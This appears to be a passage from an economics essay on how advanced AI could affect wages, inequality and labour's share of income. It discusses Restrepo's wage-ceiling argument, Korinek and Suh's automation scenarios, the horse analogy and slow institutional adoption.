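Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside the machines. People might also keep some supplementary work, but it can't pay more than the wage ceiling, because above that it would be worth automating.

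A common reply is that even a vastly superior AI would leave work such as bookkeeping to people, because it would be more useful elsewhere. People trade with others who are worse than they are at everything, because each side gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a version in which people are like ants beside an AGI that still finds it worthwhile to trade with them. Restrepo agrees that people would have work, but not that their pay would keep rising. If AI did only some of the essential tasks, its output would grow while people's stayed fixed, and the human tasks would become so scarce and valuable that it would be worth using computing for them as well.

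How wages reach the ceiling depends on whether computing is scarce. If it is, firms first automate the tasks that need the least computing, and wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful but AI can't yet do some tasks, people who can do them may earn a great deal until AI can do the last of them, when their pay drops at once.

### What the wage would buy

A wage of 50 cents an hour would not necessarily leave workers destitute if AI did every kind of work that cheaply, because prices would fall too. A meal that takes an hour's work and nothing else to produce would cost $20 at a wage of $20 and 50 cents at a wage of 50 cents, so an hour's pay would buy one meal either way.

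Restrepo uses a similar argument to prove that total wages can't end up below those in an economy without AI. Workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before, so no competitive economy could pay them less as a group. Individual workers could still lose. The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, but food also needs farmland, and the owners of AI might outbid workers for it. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand supplies of land and energy.

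Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can collapse. Their model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. Wages rise initially because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Eventually so few tasks are left that labour stops being scarce. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

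K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour. With ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, the share is about 91 per cent. In one example with that much machinery, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and then fall by about 85 per cent, all before automation is complete.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
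|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

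In the simulations, wages start at about 2.8 times what workers would earn in the model if machines could do nothing, then collapse to that level. Workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay, which is everything that machinery had added to it. This is compatible with Restrepo's proof, because the proof starts from an economy without any computing, in which workers have no such gains to lose.

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Their results also depend heavily on other assumptions. If AI speeds up invention enough, wages can recover from the collapse and grow quickly. If land or minerals limit production, wages eventually fall even under business as usual.

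### Pay differences below the ceiling

Under Restrepo's ceiling, the absolute gap between two workers' pay can shrink while the relative gap stays the same. Suppose another bookkeeper works twice as fast as the one in the example and earns $40 an hour. Replacing that bookkeeper costs $1 an hour in computing, so the faster bookkeeper's wage falls to $1 and the other's to 50 cents. The faster one still earns twice as much, but the gap has shrunk from $20 an hour to 50 cents. Much the same is true of two porters competing with a lorry when one can carry twice as much as the other.

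Pay would also depend on which tasks are hard for machines, and these are often easy for people. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can do a sum in a single operation, while people find arithmetic hard. Vision and walking over uneven ground feel effortless to people but take a great deal of computing. A gift for mental arithmetic would be worth almost nothing below the ceiling, while an ordinary person's ability to get around a cluttered house might be worth more.

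Before machines outperform everyone, the gap between workers could grow. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, each worker can do tasks up to a certain complexity. Machines overtake the least skilled workers first, and those workers' pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. A shrinking group at the top can earn more and more until machines overtake them too, and the workers with the most valuable skills then lose the most. Researchers measuring wages halfway through would therefore see AI increasing the rewards for ability, though those rewards would be gone by the end.

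### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which lost their place on farms when tractors arrived. For a long time new machinery had made horses more useful, because they were needed to pull the ploughs and carriages. Once engines could do the pulling, farmers and hauliers got rid of most of their horses within a few decades, since even a strong horse was not worth keeping if its work was worth less than its feed.

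In a 2015 essay, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee noted that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote, and that other people may prefer them for some work even when a machine is just as good. Horses could do nothing to stop tractors from replacing them. They also had no land on which to set up a zone without tractors, the option that protects workers in Restrepo's proof.

These advantages would help some people more than others. Voters can redistribute income only if their government can tax the owners of AI, who may be in another country. Many people own little beyond their home. A preference for human waiters or musicians would support some jobs, but if millions of former office workers applied for them, the pay could still be low.

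Machines that outperform people at thinking are more worrying than machines that outperformed them at physical strength. When machines made strength less valuable, cognitive skill became more valuable, and workers could train for jobs that used it. If AI did most of the thinking too, workers might move to jobs that need dexterity or personal contact, but robots could take over much of the physical work. There might not be enough well-paid jobs left for everyone.

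### Income from owning the machines

If wages stop growing at the ceiling while output keeps rising with the supply of computing, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second at their peak and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Today's computers would then match the raw computing power of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. These figures suggest that the limit is a long way off, but they are a poor guide to timing because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

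The next table shows how skill could matter less while inequality grows. Ana thinks twice as well as Ben and Cleo and earns twice as much. Cleo also owns shares in computing. AI then cuts everyone's wages by 90 per cent and makes Cleo's shares pay 15 times as much. In the last column, the government takes half of the income from shares and divides it equally among the three.

| Annual income | Before | After | After, with the tax |
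|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, strong thinker, no shares | $80,000 | $8,000 | $58,000 |
| Ben, average thinker, no shares | $40,000 | $4,000 | $54,000 |
| Cleo, average thinker, owns shares | $60,000 | $304,000 | $204,000 |

The gap between Ana's and Ben's incomes falls from $40,000 to $4,000, so differences in ability hardly affect income any more. But the highest income rises from twice the lowest to 76 times the lowest. Total income grows from $180,000 to $316,000, which is why the tax can leave Ben better off than he was at first. Ana is still worse off because she lost the extra income she earned by being unusually good at thinking.

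The numbers are invented, and the result depends on who owns the shares. If all three had owned equal amounts, AI would have made their incomes much more equal. Restrepo suggests redistributing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns. Noah Smith's warning that the owners of AI hardware might collect the gains applies much more strongly here than to the writing assistants of 2023.

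### Checking, responsibility and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The idea comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

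Slow adoption in hospitals and courts mainly affects timing. Restrepo, Korinek and Suh ask where wages end up once machines can do everything, and slow adoption would not change the answer unless it lasted forever. Timing still matters a great deal to people now at work, because most of them would finish their careers before a 50-year transition ended.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness in judging ideas. It compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated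 77 per cent among the researchers themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn's test did not measure this skill, so AI can be better than experts at running a research project but worse at choosing one.

Mathematics is one field where checking need not remain human work. Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, in October that OpenAI had released 372 major results and that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. But some came with a version that a computer program can verify step by step. Checking that a proof is correct is becoming easier, though understanding it still takes a long time. No equivalent program exists for business plans or diagnoses, so human judgement of these should stay valuable for longer.

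People may also want a human judge or lawmaker even when a machine would decide just as well, partly because they can hold a person accountable. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. They doubt that all of these jobs would last, since it would be hard to defend human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer. A government could also slow automation to protect wages. In their simulation this works, but the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have produced.

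Rules that require human involvement don't necessarily reward the best thinkers. If the law requires an accountant's signature on every tax return, and AI prepares and checks returns better than any accountant, then a mediocre accountant's signature is worth as much as a brilliant one's, and pay depends on how many people hold a licence. Differences in judgement would affect pay only where the person still catches something the machine misses.
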